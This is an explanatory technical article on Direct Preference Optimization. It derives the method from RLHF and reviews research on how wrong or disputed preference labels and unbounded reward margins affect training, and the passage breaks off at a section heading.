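# Two limitations of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO): sensitivity to wrong labels and the lack of an explicit reward function

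## What is DPO, and which part of earlier training does it remove?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train early versions of ChatGPT and Claude. In RLHF, developers first train a separate network to score answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO removes the scoring network and trains the language model directly on the judgements.

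Both methods start from the same data, a set of preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt $x$ with two answers, one labelled as chosen ($y_c$) and the other as rejected ($y_r$). The label records which answer is better but not by how much. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless set, one dataset from the original DPO experiments, holds 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two model-written answers and a label showing which one a person preferred. Developers collect comparisons because they are often easier to get than expertly written answers.

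Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole answer $y$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call a model viewed as a probability distribution over answers a policy.

### The two stages of RLHF

RLHF usually begins with a model that has been trained on good example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A frozen copy of this model serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

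In the first stage, developers train a reward model: a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. It is often the SFT model with one extra layer on top. The labels contain no such numbers, only winners and losers, so the training needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Under it, the chance that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

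$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing. The assumption is a real restriction, since it rules out circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), but it makes the training simple. Developers pick the reward model's parameters so that the labels in the data become as probable as possible, which means minimising

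$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the preference pairs.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts probability towards the answers with high scores. The quantity to maximise is

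$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, by averaging $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over answers sampled from the policy. The constant β controls the strength of the penalty. Without it, the policy could drift towards answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are unreliable, or end up producing only a handful of high-scoring answers.

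This procedure takes a lot of computation because the policy, the reference model and the reward model all have to run, PPO adds another network to estimate future reward, and the policy has to generate text throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues also describe the procedure as complex and often unstable.

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO relies on the second stage having an exact mathematical solution. *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Nathan Lambert's chapter in an online textbook on RLHF, gives the full argument, which has four steps.

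The first step finds the best possible policy for a given reward function. Write $\ell_{\pi}(x,y)$ for the log-ratio that the KL divergence averages, $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is then the average of $r(x,y) - \beta\,\ell_{\pi}(x,y)$ over the policy's answers. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

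$$\ell_{\pi}(x,y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)$$

Now define a new distribution, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

The normalising term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition, the quantity to minimise equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy does not affect $Z(x)$, so only the KL divergence matters. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

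This formula was known before DPO, but it is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are ten billion possible answers of just two tokens.

The second step turns the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Any reward function can therefore be written in terms of its optimal policy. The expression still contains the awkward term $Z(x)$, but this term depends only on the prompt.

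That is what makes the third step work. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and both rewards contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$. When one is subtracted from the other, the term cancels:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(x,y_1) - \beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(x,y_2)\big)$$

The fourth step replaces the unknown optimal policy $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$ (θ stands for its adjustable parameters), and makes the observed labels as probable as possible, just as in the training of a reward model. The result is the DPO loss:

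$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_c) - \beta\,\ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

Set beside $\mathcal{L}_R$, this is the same loss with one substitution. Where the reward model's output stood, there is now the expression

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

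which is called the implicit reward. It is positive for answers that training has made more likely than they were under the reference model, and negative for answers that training has made less likely. The reward margin of a pair is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The missing $\beta \log Z(x)$ does no harm to rankings, since it would add the same amount to every answer to a prompt. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, the substitution excludes nothing: every reward function has an equivalent of this form, with the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

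At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero, the predicted chance of each label is 50%, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If β = 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the margin becomes 0.1 × log 4, about 0.14, and the predicted chance of the label rises only to 53%. For it to reach 90%, the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's must grow to about 3.5 billion times its value under the reference model. Small changes at each token are enough to produce this growth, because an answer's probability is a product over what may be hundreds of tokens.

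The derivation shows that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, but it does not show that training with either method on the same limited set of pairs will produce the same model. Most of the dispute about DPO is over this difference between the theoretical optimum and the results of training.

### What each training step does

Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, which is

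$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_r) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_c)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The last bracket gives the direction of the update, which raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front, $\sigma(\cdot)$, is a weight between 0 and 1 that scales each pair's effect on the model. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly get more weight. For example, the weight is 0.88 if the implicit reward of the rejected answer is higher by 2, and 0.12 if it is lower by 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model's text to degenerate.

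"Wrongly" here means contrary to the label. If an annotator marks the worse answer as chosen and the model ranks the two answers correctly, the formula counts the pair as a model error and gives it a large weight.

### What is no longer produced

RLHF produces a trained policy and a separate network that can score any answer to any prompt, while DPO produces only the policy. DPO still needs a reference model, but that model exists before DPO training starts. Lambert points out that developers can compute its probabilities for the whole dataset in advance, which halves peak memory use.

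Standard DPO also removes a way to monitor training. In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy keeps generating new answers and the reward model scores them, so the developer can track the average reward of the policy's current answers. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of answer pairs and generates no new answers during training. The usual code does log the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, but those answers come from the dataset, and other models may have written them.

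### Where developers use DPO in 2025 and 2026

DPO is now mostly used as one stage of training among several. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI trains its open models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the DPO stage raised the score on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest from 66.2 to 70.7 but lowered the score on one test of instruction-following from 83.9 to 80.6. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reuses the Olmo 3 recipe for a preliminary chat model, with DPO as the last step. Other developers have moved to online DPO, in which the policy writes new answers during training and another model ranks them. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) trained the smaller of two Swiss open models with online DPO alone. This produced short, brittle answers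 in the larger model, so they first trained that one with ordinary DPO on 245,898 pairs. The French company Mistral also finishes its models with online DPO and ranks the answers with a purpose-built reward model, according to *Ministral 3* (2026). Some of the newest recipes have therefore brought back part of what DPO removed. OpenAI's guide *Direct preference optimization* explains how paying developers can run the method on OpenAI's models, but the company has closed its fine-tuning platform to new users and will let existing customers start training jobs only until January 6, 2027.

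### The two criticisms

The first criticism is that DPO fits wrong labels too closely. Annotators make mistakes and disagree with one another, and models used as judges have biases. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) lists such noise among the method's main data problems and notes that the standard loss can give biased estimates when labels are noisy. A wrong label affects the policy directly in DPO, whereas in RLHF it affects the policy only through the reward model's scores.

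The second criticism is that DPO produces no separate reward function to inspect. Someone who suspects that an RLHF model has learned to favour long or flattering answers can score such answers with the reward model. After DPO, what the model learned from the labels is mixed into its output probabilities. The implicit reward can still be computed, but how well it can replace a separate reward model is disputed.

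Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO compares with the method it replaces. They tested models with at most 6 billion parameters. In one experiment, they had policies trained to summarise Reddit posts summarise news articles, and used GPT-4 to compare the results with the news dataset's reference summaries. The DPO policy won 36% of its comparisons and the PPO policy won 26%, each at the better of two sampling settings. They called this initial evidence, and listed as an open question how a DPO policy generalises beyond its training data "compared with learning from an explicit reward function".

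## How often are preference labels wrong, and how much does that cost DPO?

The first criticism of DPO matters only if wrong labels are common and do real damage. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, put the share of noisy preference pairs at 20 to 40%, but that range combines several kinds of noise, some of which are hardly mistakes. They also found that 10 more percentage points of noise could lower a model's win rate by up to 30 points, though a loss that large appeared only when nearly half the labels were wrong.

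### What counts as a wrong label

The simplest kind of labeling error is a slip, where an annotator misreads the prompt or clicks the wrong button and reverses the label. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) models slips with a single flip rate ε, so every label has the same chance of being reversed, whatever the pair contains. When the error is a slip, a correct label exists, and asking again would usually recover it.

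When two answers are about equally good and the annotator has to pick one, the label is close to a coin toss. The Bradley-Terry model, which DPO assumes, already allows for this and predicts that annotators will quite often pick the slightly worse answer. Gao and colleagues simulated a labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry rule, with an adjustable amount of extra randomness. Interpolating between their settings, a labeller with no extra randomness would pick the lower-scoring answer in about 21% of their summarisation pairs and 29% of their dialogue pairs. So we should expect a noise rate of roughly 20–30% even from annotators who behave exactly as DPO assumes, at least when both answers come from the same model.

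Nobody can pick out such labels one at a time. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider an investigator who knows the true reward difference $d$ between two answers, sees one label, and starts out thinking a flip as likely as not. They prove that the investigator will misjudge whether the label is flipped with probability at least

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

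The probability of a flipped label is 50% for a tie, 27% for a reward difference of 1 and 5% for a reward difference of 3. Flips can be detected only on pairs where one response is clearly better.

Some labeling errors depend on the pair's content. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) mentions length and confident wording as superficial cues that sway labels. These pairs still have a correct label, but the errors are biased in the same direction, so a model can learn from them as if they were a real preference.

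Annotators also honestly disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined pairs of answers from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where annotators disagreed about which answer was better. The length of the answers played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. In about a fifth of the cases in each dataset, the prompt was ambiguous and the two answers were based on different interpretations. For example, when a user told the model to pretend to be a database server, in one answer the model said it was a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Faults in the answers, such as invented facts, played a part in only 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases.

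For most of these pairs, there is no correct label until someone sets a standard. If a company tells annotators to prefer short answers, a label favoring the longer one is wrong, but without such a rule it records one person's taste. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to running a survey, and argues that developers should choose annotators who reflect the target population instead of trying to eliminate disagreement among them. Each label in standard DPO only names a winner, so a 60–40 split shows up only if the dataset contains several people's labels for the same pair or similar ones.

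Finally, someone may flip labels on purpose. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, distinguish random annotation errors from flips that an attacker chooses to steer the policy towards a target. Each flipped pair has a correct label, and the attacker can concentrate on the pairs that most influence training.

### Measured rates

Gao and colleagues took their range from earlier work on crowd workers, language models acting as judges, and reward models. Most figures of this sort are disagreement rates, not error rates. Suppose every pair has a correct label and two annotators each miss it independently with probability $e$. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability $2e(1-e)$. Under these assumptions, disagreement of 20 to 40% between two people would mean that each is wrong about 11 to 28%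 of the time.

In newer studies, agreement between human annotators is at the low end of the older range. In *TaP* (2025), a project that generates preference data automatically, people agreed with one another on nearly 80% of 300 samples. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators comparing how AI agents' responses handled private information agreed 78% of the time. Language models agree with each other more often, above 90% of the time in *TaP*, though models with similar training may share the same biases. Agreement between people and models varies, and *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports 81% on 861 pairs of everyday plans.

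Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether either answer is better. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers and could declare a tie. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other chose a winner. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) describes the same pattern between an AI judge and native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese, with about 100 comparisons per language. When neither the judge nor the native speaker called a tie, they chose the same winner 88 to 93% of the time.

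People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 pairs of answers to their own questions, then judged them again three days later. They picked the same side 68% of the time. This rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and some of the mismatches may have been ties the second time. Still, the researchers thought the "slightly better" labels were too unreliable to use for testing their models.

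The table converts all of these figures into disagreement rates.

| Who disagrees | Data | Disagreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers and reference labels | MT-Bench (chat questions) | 19–37% | Gao and colleagues |
| AI judges and reference labels | MT-Bench | 15–34% | Gao and colleagues |
| AI judges and reference labels | Reddit summaries | 22% | Gao and colleagues |
| AI judges and reference labels | Anthropic Helpful and Harmless | about 28–30% | Gao and colleagues |
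| AI judges and reference labels | Meta helpfulness and safety data | about 41% | Gao and colleagues |
| Reward models and reference labels | Reddit summaries | 21–27% | Gao and colleagues |
| Reward models and reference labels | Meta helpfulness and safety data | 36–37% | Gao and colleagues |
| Any of four annotators | MultiPref | 39% of pairs | Zhang and colleagues |
| Any of three to five annotators | HelpSteer2 | 24% of pairs | Zhang and colleagues |
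| Two people | *TaP* sample | just over 20% | *TaP* |
| Two people | Responses of AI agents | 22% | *PrivacyAlign* |
| AI judge and person | Everyday plans | 19% | *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* |
| AI judge and person, ties left out | Answers in three languages | 7–12% | *Who Pays More for Safety?* |
| The same person, three days apart | Answers to own questions | 32% | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* |

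The rows measure different things. MultiPref used four annotators rather than two, which raises its figure because there are more chances for someone to disagree. Having more annotators also reveals more disagreement on questions of taste. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 labels for each of 500 answer pairs on open-ended prompts, and annotators often disagreed about which answer was better.

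A reasonable guess is that 10 to 20% of labels are plainly backwards, not counting ties and matters of taste. That guess is based on small samples, and the rate surely differs between datasets.

### The Google experiment

The effect of wrong labels is hard to study in real data because nobody knows which labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a T5 model with 11 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model, to score answers, and treated its scores as correct by definition. The policy was a T5-Large with 770 million parameters. The two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue.

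For each prompt, they sampled eight answers from the supervised fine-tuned policy and grouped them into four pairs. A simulated labeller chose a winner in each pair, and they then trained the policy on these choices using DPO with β = 0.5. Their win rate is the share of held-out prompts on which the gold model scored the DPO-trained policy's answer higher than the fine-tuned policy's answer.

They tried three labellers. The first reversed the correct label at random. The second followed the Bradley-Terry rule with extra randomness, so its mistakes fell mostly on close pairs. The third added a random error to each gold score before comparing the two, to imitate an imperfect reward model. They tuned each labeller to produce noise rates from 5 to 50% and repeated the experiments five to ten times.

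Below a noise rate of 30%, each 10-point increase in noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. With 45% of the labels wrong, the trained policy still beat its starting point on more than half the prompts. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, its win rate fell below half. At any given noise rate, errors from the three labellers reduced the win rate by about the same amount.

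The researchers also tested ways to reduce the harm from wrong labels. A stronger KL penalty (a larger β) did not help and sometimes made things worse. More dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) clearly hurt. Discarding pairs with similar gold scores helped, even at a threshold that removed more than half the data. This worked for the Bradley-Terry labeller and the one with errors in its scores, because their mistakes cluster on close pairs. It did not help with random flips, which are just as common among clear pairs. A real developer has no gold scores to filter by, so the result shows what good confidence estimates could achieve.

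The 30-point loss therefore applies to data in which more than 40% of labels are wrong, and hardly any measured error rates are that high. At the error rates most real datasets seem to have, the loss was noticeable but moderate. Gao and colleagues expected the pattern to hold for other training methods and language models, but did not test this.

### A test with much smaller losses

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, the study with the 861 pairs of plans, found DPO even less sensitive to wrong labels. The paper is mainly about a variant of DPO that uses graded labels, such as "70% likely to be better", but an appendix reports how plain DPO performed with flipped labels. The data came from Plasma Plan, a collection of step-by-step plans for everyday goals such as seeing a film. Each of about 60,000 training pairs contained one plan written by a person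 and one written by Google's PaLM 2-L model. An AI judge labelled the pairs, and the researchers then flipped some labels at random.

Before DPO, the policy (the smaller PaLM 2-XS) won 47.7% of its comparisons with PaLM 2-L. After DPO on unflipped labels, it won 83.2%. With 10, 20 and 30% of the labels flipped, it won 83.0, 81.5 and 79.6%. At 30%, DPO still kept about nine-tenths of its gain in win rate.

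This result deserves slightly less weight because the researchers ran each setting only once. With 861 test prompts, sampling error alone is about 1.3 points on each figure, so the test couldn't have detected a small loss at 10%. They also usually evaluated the last few saved versions of each policy and kept the one the AI judge rated best, so a policy that deteriorated late in training would have looked better than it was.

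Even so, the gap between this result and Google's is probably partly due to the data. A person and PaLM 2-L write plans in recognisably different ways, so the two plans in a pair differ consistently. DPO trained on the unflipped labels ranked 94% of such held-out pairs correctly. In the Google experiment, both answers came from the same model, so the difference between a good and a bad one was presumably much subtler.

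### Why the losses start small and then grow

A short calculation shows why consistent differences help. Implicit rewards start at zero, so every pair has the same weight at first, and a flipped pair pushes the policy as hard as a correct one would, in the opposite direction. If a random share ε of the labels is wrong, the average push keeps its direction but shrinks to $1-2\varepsilon$ times what clean labels would give: 80% of full strength at a flip rate of 10%, 40% at 30%, and 10% at 45%. The random variation that comes from having a limited number of pairs stays about the same size, so at some point it exceeds the average push.

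Im and Li formalize this as a theorem. They represent each prompt by its embedding, the language model's final internal representation of the prompt, and treat it as a point on a sphere. The prompts form two clusters, each with a different token as the correct answer. Two properties of the data matter. Separation is the angle between the centres of the clusters, and concentration, written γ, measures how tightly the points gather around those centres. The risk is the probability that the trained policy gives a new pair a reward margin of zero or less, or one minus its ranking accuracy.

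With $N$ training pairs, embeddings of dimension $d$ and sufficiently separated clusters, they prove that, with high probability,

$$\text{risk} \le c\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\Big) \quad\text{as long as}\quad \varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\Big(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\Big)$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and $O(\cdot)$ hides another constant factor. The bound on the risk does not contain ε. With enough tightly clustered data, the policy makes almost no ranking errors until the flip rate gets close to one half. For looser clusters, the number of pairs needed to tolerate a flip rate of ε grows at least in proportion to

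$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

leaving aside logarithmic factors. Going by the second factor alone, a flip rate of 10% calls for 1.6 times as many pairs as clean data, 30% for about 6 times as many, 40% for 25 times and 45% for 100 times. This fits the Google results, where extra noise was cheap at first and then very expensive. Im and Li also show that, close to ε = ½, the risk rises almost in a straight line towards one half, which is the risk of guessing.

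The theorem covers a limited number of training steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. It is limited to this period because developers usually stop early to avoid overfitting. It doesn't cover a policy trained until it has fitted each wrong label individually.

Their experiments measure ranking accuracy. They first used artificial data in 512 dimensions, varying how tightly the data clustered and the number of training examples (200, 600 or 2,000), and averaged the results over 100 runs. Accuracy fell slowly at low flip rates, and stayed high at higher flip rates with tighter clusters and more data. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on two sets of statements that Anthropic wrote to test a model's attitudes. The first set concerns a desire to remove safety precautions, and the second a willingness to make acausal trades (a kind of cooperation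 between agents that cannot communicate). The distance between the average embeddings of the two groups of prompts was 5.1 for the first set and 18.3 for the second. As the theory predicts, accuracy stayed high at much higher flip rates on the second set.

The same distance also depends on the model. For the first set, it was 3.3 in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 7.2 in a version of the 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained to follow instructions. The 3-billion-parameter model was the least robust and the instruction-tuned one the most. This is some reason to expect stronger models to be more robust to random flips, although three models from one family are weak evidence. The experiments also tested whether models rank two short answers correctly, not whether they write good long ones.

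### Plain DPO in 2026

Luo and colleagues measured the effect of wrong labels on written answers in October 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-made ratings. They flipped 0, 10, 20 or 30% of the labels at random and trained three times at each rate. Using a reward model and 2,000 prompts, they compared the results with those of DPO on the original labels. The policy trained without flips scores 50% by construction.

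When the opponent was the same policy trained on the original labels, the judge preferred plain DPO in 45.9% of comparisons at a flip rate of 10%, 41.7% at 20% and 34.5% at 30%. Starting from an even 50%, the successive drops are about 4, 4 and 7 points, in line with what Gao and colleagues saw below 30% noise. They look worse than the drops on Plasma Plan partly because the opponent there was PaLM 2-L. A slightly worse policy may still beat PaLM 2-L's plans most of the time, but it will tend to lose to an otherwise identical policy trained on better labels. A corrected loss called rDPO, given the exact flip rate, recovered only part of the difference.

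There is less evidence about ties. Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of equally rated answers, then compared plain DPO with their own variant, which is designed to detect ties and avoid learning a preference from them. With no added ties, the variant won about 58% of comparisons against plain DPO trained on the same data. With 30% added ties, it won 68.5%. This suggests that forced choices between equal answers also hurt plain DPO, though the comparison doesn't measure how much plain DPO itself declined.

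None of these tests used a model anywhere near as large as the ones companies now deploy.

### What random flips leave out

Researchers usually add flipped labels to data that already contains errors. If a quarter of the original labels are wrong, flipping 10% of all labels at random raises the true error rate from 25% to only 30%, because some flips correct existing mistakes. Flipping 30% raises it to 40%. Im and Li cite an estimate of 25 to 30% noise in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, and chose cleaner datasets for that reason. In a test on UltraFeedback, a flip rate of zero means only that no flips were added, so the test measures the damage from the extra errors but not from the errors already in the baseline data.

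A more serious limitation is that random flips don't favor any particular kind of answer. They weaken the training signal without biasing it, so more data can make up for them. Systematic errors, however, can bias the policy. For example, if annotators who misjudge a pair usually do so because they favor the longer answer, those mistakes teach the policy that longer is better, and collecting more labels from the same people reinforces that bias.

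Luo and colleagues compared random and patterned label errors in a simulation where they knew the true preference. They represented that preference as a direction in a space of features and measured the angle between it and the direction DPO learned. Averaged over error rates from 10 to 40%, the angle was 0.38 radians (about 22 degrees) when labels were flipped at random, and 0.59 radians (about 34 degrees) when the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. With correct labels, it was about 9 degrees in both designs. The same number of wrong labels therefore did considerably more harm when they followed a pattern. The simulation used a simple linear model, and the size of the effect could be quite different in a language model.

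The Google finding that all three labellers did equal harm doesn't contradict this, because they differed in which pairs they got wrong, but none favoured any trait, such as length or flattery.

Evaluation can also hide a shared bias. In the Plasma Plan study, the AI model that labelled the training pairs also judged the final plans. If that model favours plans with more steps, a policy that learns to add steps will score well even when the extra steps don't improve the plans.

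In other respects, random flips may overstate the harm from real labelling errors. They reverse clear-cut pairs as often as close ones, whereas people seldom prefer an obviously bad answer. A reversed label on a close pair teaches the policy to prefer an answer that is almost as good. However, Gao and colleagues found that at the same noise rate, a Bradley-Terry labeller, which errs more often on close pairs, did about as much damage as random flips.

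Experimenters can't simulate honest disagreement by flipping labels. Each of these tests compares a policy trained on corrupted labels with one trained on better labels, and when people want different things, there are no better labels to train the second policy on.

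## Why can DPO fit a wrong label without limit?

The DPO loss on a pair keeps falling as the reward margin grows, however large the margin already is. This makes the policy overconfident even when the label is correct. If the label is wrong, training keeps making the worse answer more likely relative to the better one, without limit. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes DPO prone to overfitting, and that the KL penalty does nothing to prevent it.

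Their argument concerns where training would end if it ran forever. The evidence against DPO is much weaker for a language model trained for only one or two passes through the data.

### From one label to an infinite reward

There is little data on each pair of answers. If a pair has only one label, the chosen answer received every recorded vote, so the observed chance of preferring it is 100%. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, describe such one-sided preferences as the usual case.

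Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 100% preference requires an infinite reward difference $d$, because the logistic function approaches 1 but never reaches it. The formula for the optimal policy then gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}\, \exp\!\Big(-\frac{d}{\beta}\Big)$$

With a reward difference of 3, the exponential factor is 0.74 at β = 10 and about $10^{-13}$ at β = 0.1. If the difference is infinite, the factor is zero at every β, so the optimal policy never produces the rejected answer, even if the developer chose a large β to keep the policy close to the reference model.

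Real preferences are rarely unanimous. Azar and colleagues consider a pair on which 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, which corresponds to a reward difference of log 4, or about 1.4. A developer who collects one label will get a vote for B one time in five, and whichever answer gets the vote will look certain to be better in the data. Three labels will still all agree 52% of the time (51.2% for A and 0.8% for B), and ten labels will all agree about 11% of the time.

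When every label for a pair of answers favors the same one, DPO's optimum gives the other answer zero probability. If four-fifths of people prefer answer A and one-fifth prefer B, a policy at the optimum for a single vote never gives the answer that lost, even when that answer is A.

No policy with finite parameters reaches this optimum. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) shows more generally that if a model can classify all its training examples correctly, the logistic loss has no finite minimum point, whereas the squared loss does. This also limits the result that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum. Azar and colleagues prove that result under the condition that a best-fitting reward function exists, which they add to exclude infinite rewards. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), a variant of DPO, still assumes that the training loss attains its minimum. That assumption fails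 when each pair has one label and the model is flexible enough to fit every pair.

### Why the KL penalty does not help

To find the source of the problem, Azar and colleagues write down a more general objective, which they call Ψ-preference optimisation (ΨPO):

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

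Here μ is the policy that generated the answers in the dataset, and Ψ can be any function that never decreases. The policy scores higher for answers that people tend to prefer to those in the dataset, and Ψ determines how much higher.

RLHF and DPO correspond to one particular choice, the logit:

$$\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The logit $\Psi$ is the inverse of the logistic function, so if the Bradley-Terry model holds, $\Psi(p(y \succ y'))$ equals $r(y) - r(y')$. Averaging over $y'$ leaves $r(y)$ minus a constant, which gives the RLHF objective from before.

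The logit magnifies differences between probabilities near 0 and 1. Raising an answer's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% increases the policy's reward as much as raising it from 50% to 91%, which is hard to justify as a description of what people want. At exactly 100%, the logit is infinite.

The KL penalty, by contrast, is bounded. For a policy that puts all its probability on one answer, the penalty is $\beta \log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$. If the reference model gives that answer a probability of one in a million, the penalty is about 14β. It is larger for a long text, but always finite. Increasing β strengthens the penalty for moving away from the reference model, but no finite β makes it large enough to offset an infinite reward.

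### The pull of a flipped pair

Training takes finitely many steps, so how the model approaches this optimum also matters. The gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the reward of the answer labelled as better minus the reward of the other. Suppose the model has learned to favour the truly better answer by a margin of 3 on a set of similar pairs. A correctly labelled pair then has a weight of about 0.05, while a pair with a flipped label has $m = -3$ and a weight of about 0.95, roughly twenty times as much.

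A small share of flipped pairs can therefore dominate the later part of training. If one pair in ten is flipped and every margin has a magnitude of 3, the flipped pairs account for 69% of the total weight. A flipped pair's weight becomes small only if the model reverses its ranking to match the wrong label, and it never reaches zero.

This last stage is slow because, for a single pair under plain gradient descent, the margin grows roughly with the logarithm of training time. Going from a margin of 5 to a margin of 10 takes more than 140 times as long as going from 0 to 5. The margin has no upper limit, but a developer would stop training well before it became enormous.

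Repeated labels on the same pair change the picture completely. Suppose A is better, the developer collects a large number of labels on this one pair, and a share ε of them are flipped. The loss is then lowest where the pulls in the two directions balance:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) = \varepsilon\,\sigma(m) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With 20% of the labels flipped, the best margin is log 4, or about 1.4. The policy still favours A, but less strongly than it would with no flips, when the best margin is infinite. If the same 20% of flips are instead spread over separate pairs with one label each, a model that can fit every pair individually will push a fifth of them towards an infinite margin in the wrong direction.

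### A loss with a finite target

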